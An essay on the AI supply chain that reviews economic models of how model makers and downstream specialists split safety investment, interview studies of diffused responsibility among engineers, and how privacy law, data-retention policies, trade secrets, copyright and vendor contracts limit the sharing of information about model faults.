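In words, safety and performance must not interfere with each other so much that a firm would invest in only one of them. If the firms would spend nothing on safety without regulation, a floor could not make matters worse. For floors on both firms to benefit both, the theorem requires the absolute value of *h* to be below the same limit. This excludes cases where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, in which the market may already encourage enough of both.

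The researchers also let the firms bargain over the share in 49,686 simulated games. They tried three methods, choosing the share that maximised the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller of the two. Some floors backfired under all three.

### When separate firms do better

The comparison with a single owner assumed that the owner is as good at both jobs as the separate firms, but often it won't be. A company that has worked with hospitals for years may find clinical errors much more cheaply than a maker of general-purpose models could.

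Suppose the specialist's cost is 0.5 instead of 1. The maker still contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75. A single owner without the specialist's skill, whose second-stage cost is 3, would add 0.5 at the first stage and only 0.17 at the second, for a total of 0.67. The two firms therefore make the safer product, even though each gets only half of the return.

This happens only if the gap in skill is large. With these numbers, the owner's second-stage cost must be more than 2, which is four times the specialist's. An owner that bought the specialist and kept its staff would do better than either, reaching 1.5. A model maker that takes over its customers' work could therefore lose more in expertise than it gains from better incentives.

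Base models also have many customers, which favours dividing the work. If four identical specialists each pay the maker half of their revenue, the maker earns money in four markets from one investment in the base model. With all costs at 1, the maker raises safety to 1.0, and each specialist then raises its own product's safety to 1.25. A company that built everything itself for only one of those markets would stop at 1.0. A single owner of all four products would still do best, but few organisations could run a hospital app, a legal assistant and two other businesses equally well.

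However, some customers add nothing to the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) introduced this kind of game in *Fine-Tuning Games* and found that specialists fall into three groups. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out of the market. That game was about performance, but a free-rider would add nothing to safety either.

### Whether buyers reward safety

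All these calculations assume that customers can see how safe a product is and pay more for a safer one. Qian and colleagues point out that AI products are hard to judge, partly because buyers can't easily predict how often a product will make things up. Their example is DoNotPay, which advertised itself as the "world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise.

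Safety may not attract customers even when they can see it. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9, but *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that the company's safety campaign didn't give it an edge over competitors. This is one anecdote from another industry, but it's a reason not to assume that *r* is large.

If buyers pay for only a fifth of the safety they receive, *r* falls from 1 to 0.2. The separate firms then reach 0.1 and the single owner reaches 0.2. The owner still does twice as well, but both products are much less safe. The buyers' ignorance matters more than the difference between the two products, and merging the firms would not fix it.

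Regulation looks better in this case. A floor of 0.3 on the specialist would have no effect when *r* is 1, but would triple safety when *r* is 0.2. Only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 would backfire, because a weak rule has less to undermine when the market rewards safety less.

### Safety as a single number

In the game, the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves out. Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares this to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to find any problems.

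The comparison works less well for base models. A cook can send back bad fish, but Laufer acknowledges in the same article that a specialist can't easily identify weaknesses it has inherited from a base model. If the maker stopped training its model to refuse dangerous requests, the app company might be unable to repair the damage and both firms could lose sales, which makes the cut less attractive to the maker. The game also leaves out the danger that the finished app could pass a regulator's clinical tests while the inherited fault goes unnoticed.

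The game also assumes that the specialist never makes the product less safe. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so some specialists lower safety by accident. Laufer and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it for later research.

### A rival model without backfiring

They also left open what happens when specialists compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots built on its model. The model cuts the firms' costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice, which loses them customers or gets them fined. The provider and the firms can both reduce these accidents by training the model on more safety data.

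If a firm collects *k* examples and the provider collects *n*, the firm has the equivalent of *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ examples. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The cost of producing one unit, including accidents, is *a* + *b*/*N*^*q*, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much poor training adds, and *q* measures how fast training helps. Each firm tops up its data to a target:

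*K* = (*qbA*/λ)^(1/(1+*q*))

Here λ is the price of an example and *A* measures how much the firm's profit depends on its costs. Suppose the target is 1,000 examples. If the provider's work is worth 400 of them, each firm collects the other 600. If it is worth 700, each firm collects 300 and the total is still 1,000. Firms cut back when the provider does more, but never by so much that the total falls.

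Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals, which is a gain for that firm but not for the industry. But more competition doesn't always make products safer, because having more competitors also reduces each firm's profits, and Tsoy finds that this can lower total investment.

The provider has the weaker incentive to invest in safety. It invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it gets only part of the value it creates. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates separately. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

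In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for either side never reduces total safety investment. If the minimum is too strict, firms may refuse to use the AI model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy's result differs from the 2025 game's, which Tsoy attributes to that game's simple cost formula and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining over fees.

The bargaining is probably the most important of these. In the 2025 game, the maker receives a share of revenue, so the specialist's costs don't reduce its income. In Tsoy's, the fee depends on the customer's profit, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers can't charge them as much. In the original example, if the maker received half of the profit left after the specialist's safety costs, instead of half of the revenue, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and a floor below 0.75 would have no effect.

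Real contracts probably include both kinds. If a new law raises customers' testing costs, a small app company that pays a published price per request won't get a discount, but a large customer that negotiates its own terms might. Such a law therefore seems more likely to backfire where many small firms buy from a large maker at a fixed price.

Tsoy's model has its own weak points. Its results cover everyday errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that the competing firms are identical, that enforcement is perfect, and that firms are worse off when their chatbots cause harm. If nobody traces a harm to the product, the firm has little reason to prevent the next one.

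Qian and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about price competition. In their analysis, two firms fine-tune one provider's AI model. Policies that push down the firms' prices also reduce what each firm earns from a better product, so the firms may spend less on fine-tuning. Policies that make the firms compete on quality, such as action against misleading claims, always leave consumers better off but reduce the firms' profits. Quality in this analysis isn't the same as safety, but the result supports helping buyers tell good products from bad ones.

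### Evidence from real companies

All three models are theoretical. Laufer writes in the 2026 article that the game "is not a measure of any existing law", and Laufer and colleagues considered the effects of each way of regulating AI too difficult to measure. The theorems prove that the incentive to cut back on safety follows from the models' assumptions, but they can't establish that any company has acted on it.

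A good test would compare what model makers spent on safety before and after a rule that applied only to their customers. Such a rule may be hard to find. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts duties on both makers and customers. The game also leaves out some of the reasons makers have to invest in safety. OpenAI sells its own chatbot as well as access to its models, so neglecting the safety of a base model would hurt its own product too.

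Individual cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI and the toymaker FoloToy both acted on the talking bear's unsafe answers only after a consumer group published them. Each company may have left the testing to the other, as the game predicts, or both may have tested the bear and missed the problem. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what each company spent on testing.

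## Which working habits and business interests keep the stages apart?

Individual engineers decide what to check and whom to ask, usually based on what they think their job is. Economic models of safety spending leave this out because they treat each firm as a single party that weighs costs against revenue. Widder and Nafus asked 27 people who build AI, all but one of them men, how far their responsibility extended. They interviewed employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

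The interviewees readily agreed that AI can cause harm, but they nearly always thought someone outside their team was responsible for preventing it.

### Someone else's job

The interviewees' views on who was responsible depended partly on how close they were to a finished product. A university researcher at the top of the chain had developed a general procedure for making models more accurate. He called its possible uses "potentially endless" and saw no danger in it beyond the ways people can misuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared his work to making the machines that make pipes. A customer might turn a pipe into a gun barrel, he said, but "I didn't make the gun." Widder and Nafus object that a method for improving any model also improves harmful ones.

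An engineer in the middle of the process had built a machine translation demo from existing models and an open-source framework. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had made it. He also didn't think dealing with biased translations was his job. He thought any translation engineer who picked up his work would know about bias, and that the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service.

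People near the bottom of the supply chain could see possible harms more clearly. The technical lead at the virtual-reality firm, which sold to the defence industry, said his company vetted its customers. He could imagine how someone might rework its software to hurt people, but he was trying to stop talking to customers altogether.

Widder and Nafus don't count how many people at each level held these views, so the evidence for the pattern is a few detailed examples. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) adds that people downstream often feel unequipped to repair faults they inherit. A fault can pass through the whole chain if the people upstream consider their work too general to examine and the people downstream feel unable to fix it.

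Companies can use the same argument. In 2023, critics objected that Kenyan workers were earning less than $2 an hour to filter traumatic content for ChatGPT. According to Widder and Wong, OpenAI replied in part that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor, which managed the workers' pay and mental health concerns.

Managers reinforce these habits when they assign work. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that he had no time set aside to think about responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. At another company, a researcher who talked to customers thought he might be better suited than an engineer to fill in the ethics questionnaire, but it wasn't his role. Some teams gave such paperwork to contractors, so it had much the same low status as data work.

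Dataset documentation can't always make up for a model builder's unfamiliarity with how the data was collected. A student building software to detect cancer in X-rays didn't know how the X-ray machine's light levels affected the images, or even what the machine looked like. A better description of the dataset might not have helped much, because the student lacked the background to interpret it.

### Why some engineers cared about distant harms

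Some interviewees did worry about people far down the chain, usually because something outside their technical role had connected them to those people. One worked for a company that cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using his team's software unethically. He thought owners acted in such cases because a bad reputation costs money. Another found it hard to tell friends what he did. They asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, and he couldn't say that nobody used AI for that.

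Direct experience also helped. A team developing a body scanner tested it on each other and talked frankly about how it felt to see the results. On another team, an engineer watched videos that a client had supplied for what it called "object tracking". The videos showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the software would report a worker who took a break as doing nothing. Her team kept postponing the project until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only one who looked at the data. If so, the usual division of work would have hidden the problem from her colleagues.

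### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computing was prone to the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a result and it is hard to say who is morally responsible. In the translation demonstration, the framework's makers didn't choose the data, the engineer didn't design the framework, and a client would have done neither. Each could truthfully say that others had made most of the decisions, and someone who got a bad translation would have nobody obvious to complain to.

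In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) describes the same problem at a multinational company where she had worked with engineers and designers for twenty years. "No one of us is responsible for the outcomes of our collective labor," she writes. She thinks two attitudes make this worse. In "design from nowhere", designers treat a product as a finished object that will work anywhere, so they see no need to consider their own position or the user's. In "detached intimacy", they become very close to their colleagues and employer but lose touch with outsiders who might challenge them.

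Her alternative is "located accountability". Everyone sees a system from a particular place and so sees only part of it. Suchman argues that this limited view makes people answerable for the part they can see and for how they connect it with what others see, rather than excusing them from responsibility. She also doubts that people can package knowledge and hand it over as if on an assembly line. They have to meet and learn something of each other's work.

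Suchman's example is a law firm where temporary workers labelled thousands of documents for a database. The lawyers, who seldom visited the floor where the labelling was done, thought it was mindless work, and managers considered sending it to the Philippines. Suchman's team watched the workers and found that the labelling took a lot of interpretation and judgement. The workers' supervisor believed that the lawyers underused the database because they didn't know what it could do. This happened long before today's AI models, but people who use data now can also mistake labelling for mindless work.

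### The argument for a narrower responsibility

Engineers have a good argument for limiting their responsibility. We don't normally blame people for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who publishes a software library can't follow what every user does with it. Making every engineer responsible for every possible use could also make safety worse. Thousands of people would spend time on questions they aren't qualified to judge, and each might assume that somebody else had looked more carefully.

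Responsibility without authority is also unfair. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is responsible on paper but has no power to intervene. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but had no say in it, so it would have been odd to blame him if the executives had kept the contracts.

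Suchman accepts much of this. She thinks designers' control over technology is an illusion and that they should give it up. But designers still have some control. One team that Widder and Nafus heard about removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Others could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work. Widder and Nafus also noticed that interviewees often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The translation engineer, for instance, said that the data "was taken from official available sources".

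I find no good reply to the argument where blame is concerned, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet.

Engineers who can't control a customer can still tell that customer which data the model was trained on and where it tends to fail. A narrow job is safe only if somebody with enough authority has assigned the remaining work to someone else. Widder and Nafus suggest that a manager who can see beyond one part of the system should decide who does which work.

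### The same gaps inside one organisation

The stages can stay apart even when the people working on them share an employer. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. About half worked mainly on models, and the rest included software engineers, managers and operations staff. Their teams came into conflict when deciding what the model had to do, getting training data, and fitting the model into a product.

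The trouble over requirements depended on what the organisation built first.

| Built first | Organisations | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 13 | The product team joins late with little influence, and users' other needs get neglected |
| The product | 13 | The product team promises things no model can do, or gives the model team only vague goals |
| Both together | 2 | Fewer problems, because data scientists can reject unrealistic demands early |

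In one project, a manager wanted to claim that the system would never raise a false alarm, and a data scientist had to explain that this wouldn't work. Building the model and the rest of the system together seems to work best, but two organisations are too few to prove it. Whichever was built first, model teams rarely received any requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees from model teams had been given a fairness requirement, while nine said fairness wasn't a concern for them yet.

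Training data caused the most complaints. In most of the organisations, the team that built the model did not collect, own or understand the data. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and instructions to build a model from it. Another worked with a shared database that had thousands of columns because other teams kept adding to it, and nobody kept track of what the columns meant.

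The people who built the model often considered their job finished once it was ready to go into the product. Several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system, and some companies left that testing to a quality department with no experience of machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected data on how their product behaved in use, and the model team couldn't always see that data.

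Teams in the same company have their own priorities, which helps explain why these gaps persist. One model team asked the group that ran its company's data warehouse for data but got little help, because it was hard to measure what the project would add to profits. Model teams in this position almost never got a promise of regular data in a fixed format.

By contrast, model teams that could hire an outside firm to collect or label data were noticeably more satisfied, since a paying customer can set terms. But when one team gave several labelling companies the same unclear instructions, the companies disagreed widely about the labels. Still, the comparison suggests that being in separate companies may matter less than whether people can insist on getting what they need.

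Nahar and Lewis interviewed few managers, no dedicated data specialists and no clients. Nobody asked the people who ran the data warehouse why they refused, and they might have had good reasons.

### What later interviews add

Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, studied one project in more detail, a Brazilian state court's system for proposing settlements of consumers' complaints against an electricity company. Two data scientists and six software engineers worked on it in separate groups, each with its own two-week goals.

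All three of the earlier problems appeared. The requirements were vague and kept changing. Valid data took months to arrive, so the data scientists used invented data and had to redo work when the real data turned out different. The software engineers called the model a "black box" and couldn't tell whether they were sending it the right information. They discovered mistakes in what they sent only in testing, and sometimes learned of a change because part of the system had stopped working.

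Everyone got on well and answered each other's messages, but that evidently wasn't enough to close the gaps. Having legal experts close at hand did help. The software engineers built a labelling tool for them, and the experts were available whenever the data scientists had questions, which one data scientist called essential. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four interviews about a project at the researchers' own university, but it suggests that a team can have the same gaps as a chain of companies and can close some of them.

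*Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim and Lima, 2024) followed this up with two group discussions among seven practitioners. The participants thought working together mattered most when arranging access to data and when putting a model into service, both of which are handovers.

Nguyen and colleagues reanalysed interviews with 27 other AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical jobs and the rest worked on legal or social questions. They marked 23 passages about responsibility getting lost within an organisation and 24 about it getting lost between organisations. The counts don't measure how common either problem is, but the experts clearly saw responsibility getting lost inside organisations as well as between them. One engineer imagined AI developers copying a manufacturer that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component."

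The interviews and literature review support the claim that extra effort by individuals won't achieve much if nobody has the authority to act. They can't establish Nguyen and colleagues' stronger claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangements change.

### Separate targets and standard products

Some of the separation between stages saves money. A company usually judges each team by its own results, so time spent helping another team counts against it. In the Brazilian project, software engineers sometimes needed a change to the model that wasn't on the data scientists' task list, so finished features had to wait. Separate firms face a similar problem with safety work.

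A supplier also saves money by selling one general product to everybody. The virtual-reality firm had met most of its customers in person, but its technical lead said this "doesn't scale". Another of Widder and Nafus's interviewees knew the clients who used his team's framework, but he expected to lose track after a public release, when there might be 10,000 of them.

A supplier that spent one working day a year keeping in touch with each of 10,000 customers would need about 45 full-time employees to do it. A startup couldn't afford that, but a large model maker probably could, so the biggest suppliers are at least partly choosing not to know their customers. However, customers may not want to tell suppliers how they use AI. A computer science professor told Nguyen and colleagues that a company's use of AI can be almost a trade secret, because it reveals the market the company is aiming for.

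People who understand the subject are also expensive. One of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees wanted to spend a week or two with a single person who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". The expert's employer pays for that time immediately, but the benefit comes months later, when somebody else avoids an error. Thorough work can take far longer. Widder and Nafus describe a project in North Carolina where researchers could have used a standard patient intake form immediately, but instead spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers, and further months in other regular meetings, to create a new one.

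Commercial interests can also bring the stages closer. One company offered its machine learning framework both as open-source code and as a download for people who registered with an email address. An engineer there preferred registration because it let the company identify and contact its users. Other interviewees thought a reputation for responsible AI would help win customers, although some suspected that executives used "responsible AI" as a slogan.

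### Dependence on a supplier

A customer that relies heavily on one supplier may stay even when it is unhappy, because switching would cost more than it expects to gain. Economists call this lock-in. The technical lead at the virtual-reality firm did not trust Facebook, but his product used Facebook's headsets and reached customers through its platform. He described this as "putting our foundation on sand". A supplier has less reason to answer difficult questions from a customer that can't easily leave.

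In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report warns that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

That warning relies on a comparison with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They consider models harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

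Evidence from the companies suggests that lock-in varies a great deal. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Open weights also give customers some protection, because a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

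A company can also use a developer's model without having any relationship with the developer. Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and its Chinese models helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so they had no contract under which they could ask how a model was trained. Customers further down the chain may know even less. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

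The report has an obvious political purpose, which is clear from the title of its press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairs want Washington to support American alternatives and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to make removal sound difficult. DoorDash was answering a congressional investigation and had a reason to make removal sound easy, which makes its six-month estimate more convincing. That estimate has little to do with China, since an American model built as deeply into the same system would presumably take about as long to replace.

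## Which laws and contracts stop knowledge from crossing between the stages?

A company that uses a model without a contract has no right to demand information from the model's developer. A contract can grant that right, but it can also forbid each side from repeating what it learns. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI services usually come on standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers, so a small customer such as a clinic mostly has to accept the supplier's wording. Privacy, trade-secret and copyright law also limit sharing in order to protect people or companies, but they all permit some sharing that companies often don't do.

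### Patients' records

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. This rule gives patients some assurance about where their records will go when they tell a doctor things they wouldn't tell a software company.

Suppose a hospital records visits to treat patients, and a model summarises forty of those visits wrongly. Sending the forty records to the model maker for retraining would use them for a new purpose. The hospital would have to consider how closely retraining relates to treatment, how it could affect the patients, and what safeguards apply. Health data has extra protection, so the hospital would also need a further legal ground, such as the patients' explicit consent or a law on medical research.

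The model maker has even less freedom. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on a customer's behalf is a "processor" and may act only on the customer's instructions. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which govern business use of the Grok models formerly sold by xAI, give SpaceXSI this role. If a processor decided on its own to study its customers' failed cases, it would take on the full duties of an organisation that collects data for its own ends.

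The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, and it treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if the researchers apply proper safeguards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. But it forbids them to pass that data to anyone else, so a maker can't use this permission to help a deployer with its own bias checks.

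The main US law on health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It gives a hospital several ways to report a failure.

| What the hospital sends | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Error rates for groups too large to identify anyone | None |
| Records without 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates | The hospital doesn't know of any way to identify patients from the rest |
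| Records without names but with dates and towns | A signed agreement, and a purpose such as research or quality improvement |
| Full records | Usually a contract for work on the hospital's behalf, or the patient's permission |

The second option can remove the evidence needed to evaluate a model. The dispute over Epic's sepsis model depended on whether its alarms came before or after doctors began treatment, which nobody could check from records that give only the year. A hospital could instead give the number of hours between events, or use the third option and keep the dates.

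An exception for medical products also allows a hospital to send identifiable records to a company regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to report a fault in a product the company is responsible for. A transcription app might not count as such a product.

HIPAA rarely stops a hospital from telling a model maker that something is wrong. But if the maker receives full patient records to provide a service, HIPAA normally bars it from using them to improve the product it sells to everyone else.

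### Suppliers that keep no copies

Many business customers want their supplier to keep none of their data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the supplier deletes each request and answer almost immediately. This protects customers from leaks and from curious staff, and leaves the supplier with nothing to hand over if a court demands records.

Under its strict version of zero retention, SpaceXSI deletes content when it delivers the answer or an hour after processing, whichever comes first, and keeps no logs, even for safety or debugging. Customers may send it American health records only if they have signed a HIPAA agreement and use zero retention, so when the model gets a patient's summary wrong, only the hospital has evidence of the error.

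In June 2026, Anthropic started requiring that requests and answers from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rule. Stored records can reveal attacks spread over many requests that each look innocent alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the requirement "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

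OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system, then in testing, that looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's machines or is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must keep for review because the law requires it to report them.

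Two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement after businesses complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). "Drops" is too strong, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, still lists 30 days as the default. Eligible customers can have zero retention on some of these models for their own internal applications, but only until Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage.

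These arrangements would do little to reveal an ordinary medical error. They screen for misuse, and a summary that leaves out a drug looks harmless to anyone who wasn't in the room. The consequences may not appear in the patient's record until long after the 30 days end.

A model maker that has the failed case may still not be allowed to learn from it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid the company to train on customers' content and treat that content as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 barred it from using content to improve its services unless the customer agreed. (The current version dates from January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.) These terms reassure customers such as hospitals that their notes won't appear in someone else's chatbot.

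Both agreements do let the supplier use feedback. A hospital can describe a fault, illustrate it with a few invented patients, and send this to the supplier without revealing anything about a real person. The supplier can then turn the examples into a test. This requires the hospital to notice the fault and take the trouble to report it.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret law prevents rivals from taking the results of expensive work. It also gives companies a reason to be cautious, because a firm may lose the protection if it tells customers who haven't promised confidentiality how it trained a model.

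Trade secrets can include the mix of training data, the instructions for labellers and the list of known failures. A deployer would want all of these, and trade-secret law doesn't prevent the owners from publishing them or sharing them with customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Such an agreement lets knowledge pass from one company to the next but can stop it from going further. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could ask once a year for the latest independent audit of OpenAI's security, but had to keep it confidential. The company behind the transcription app could have read the audit, but would have needed OpenAI's permission to show it to a clinic. The agreement also barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without permission, so a clinic might not have been able to find out from the app company's website whose model the app used.

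Data workers sign these agreements too. Some secrecy is reasonable, since they may see medical records or products that aren't on sale yet. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to apply safeguards to every person and system that handles confidential data, which is ordinary security. The agreements that Ahmad describes go further and help keep workers from learning which company they work for. As a result, a worker who knows that an instruction produces bad labels can't warn the model's users and wouldn't know where to find them.

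The law makes some exceptions for whistleblowers. Since 2016, US federal law has protected people who report a suspected breach of the law by revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official. EU rules protect people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing in the public interest. A careless labelling instruction usually breaks no law, so neither exception clearly covers a worker who reports one.

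### The risk of naming the training data

Copyright law allows a model maker to say what it trained on, since a list of titles isn't a copy of the works. But such a list can help writers and artists sue the model maker for copying their work without permission.

Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate website, as a source of training data. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper. Eleven days after they sued, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. That is too soon to assume that this lawsuit caused the change, though other authors had already sued OpenAI. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued it hadn't shown that the training harmed the market for their books.

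In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, even though the judge had ruled that the training itself was lawful. Because such claims can be this expensive, a model maker's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish as little as possible.

That advice also keeps deployers from learning things unrelated to authors. The app company can't find out whether the base model's training data included one hospital's records or the company's own test questions. A maker could answer some such questions at little legal risk, for example by publishing how much of its medical text is in Spanish or by checking a customer's test against its data. Giving outsiders the data itself is harder because it involves making new copies, which may need the owners' permission.

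Anthropic promises in its terms to defend paying customers against claims that the data used to train its models infringed someone's rights. This protects customers, but it also gives them one less reason to ask what the data was.

### Limits on testing and on sharing the results

Until recently, xAI, a large model maker, barred its customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its service (*Terms of Service*, May 2026). A company has good reason to stop people from attacking its computers, but "benchmark" could also cover a hospital running 500 test cases to see how often the model gets drug names right. The same terms let xAI use anonymised customer data for its own benchmarking.

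The October terms, issued under the SpaceXSI name, no longer include the ban in their main list of restrictions, although customers must also follow a separate use policy. The terms make "performance information relating to the Services" confidential, but it is unclear whether this covers a hospital's own measurements. The hospital could argue that its figures fall under the exception for independently developed information and that it owns the model's answers. SpaceXSI could reply that an error rate is performance information under any ordinary meaning of the term.

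Reporting the fault to the supplier could also make it harder for the hospital to warn others. The October terms give SpaceXSI ownership of customers' feedback. They also make the company's technology confidential, and they define that technology to include feedback. Read literally, the terms may require a hospital that has sent the supplier a report on the fault to get permission before sending the same report to another hospital. A court might not accept that reading, but a cautious hospital lawyer might not want to take the risk. The hospital can still make disclosures that the law requires, normally after notifying the company.

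Other suppliers are more open. The use restrictions in Anthropic's main terms ban reverse engineering and building a competing product, but don't mention benchmarks. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from showing the output of unfinished products to third parties, which is understandable because those products may soon change. But Google exempts many models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its main business platform.

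A customer who uses a model through a cloud provider may also have to follow the model maker's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers to accept the licence of the company that made the model.

SpaceXSI, Anthropic and, in its 2025 agreement, OpenAI all disclaim any promise that their services are fit for a particular purpose. The same wording appears in the Creative Commons Attribution licence that many public datasets carry. Some disclaimer is fair, because a maker of general-purpose models can't vouch for every use its customers think of. In American sales law, though, an implied promise of fitness arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. A supplier that has disclaimed this promise has less reason to find out what the buyer is doing, although the clause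 doesn't prevent it from asking.

### An earlier case in medical software

Contracts for electronic patient records have restricted American hospitals in a similar way. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that "hold harmless" clauses protected vendors from liability even for faults they knew about, on the theory that a trained clinician should catch the software's mistakes. They also described clauses that kept hospitals from telling each other about the faults. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts from public hospitals and health systems, and all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

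Vendors had a real interest in keeping competitors from copying their screens, but a doctor who wants to warn colleagues about a confusing dosage menu needs to show it to them.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, through federal rules that took effect in 2020, bars vendors of certified health-record software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience with it. Vendors can still restrict some disclosures, such as those about products that aren't on the market yet, but they can't restrict reports of hazards to government agencies or patient safety organisations at all. They also can't enforce older contract clauses that break these rules. University of Michigan researchers published a critical test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, but that alone doesn't prove that they needed the new rules to do so.

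The rules apply to vendors of certified health software. A company that sells a general-purpose language model usually isn't one, so a hospital may be free to criticise its record system in public but unsure whether it can also criticise the AI model it uses with that system.

### One fault and three organisations

Suppose an American hospital buys a model that summarises recorded visits directly from its maker. A nurse checks 600 summaries against the recordings and finds that the model left out a medicine in 24 of the 200 visits with an interpreter (12%) and in 16 of the other 400 (4%). The hospital doesn't know that the maker told its labelling contractor to mark speech in other languages as background noise. Several data workers thought this instruction was a mistake.

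| Who could tell whom | What | Does the law forbid it? | What else may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to maker | The two error rates | No | Staff time |
| Hospital to maker | Recordings of the 24 visits | Yes, without a suitable agreement or the patients' permission | The maker may refuse to store them |
| Hospital to other hospitals | The two error rates | No | A clause on performance information |
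| Maker to hospital | The labelling instruction | No, it is the maker's own secret | The maker's choice |
| Maker to hospital | Other customers' reports of the same fault | Not if it leaves out patients' details | Promises of confidentiality to those customers |
| Maker to contractor | That the instruction caused harm | No | The maker's choice |
| Contractor to maker | The workers' doubts | No | Fear of losing the contract |
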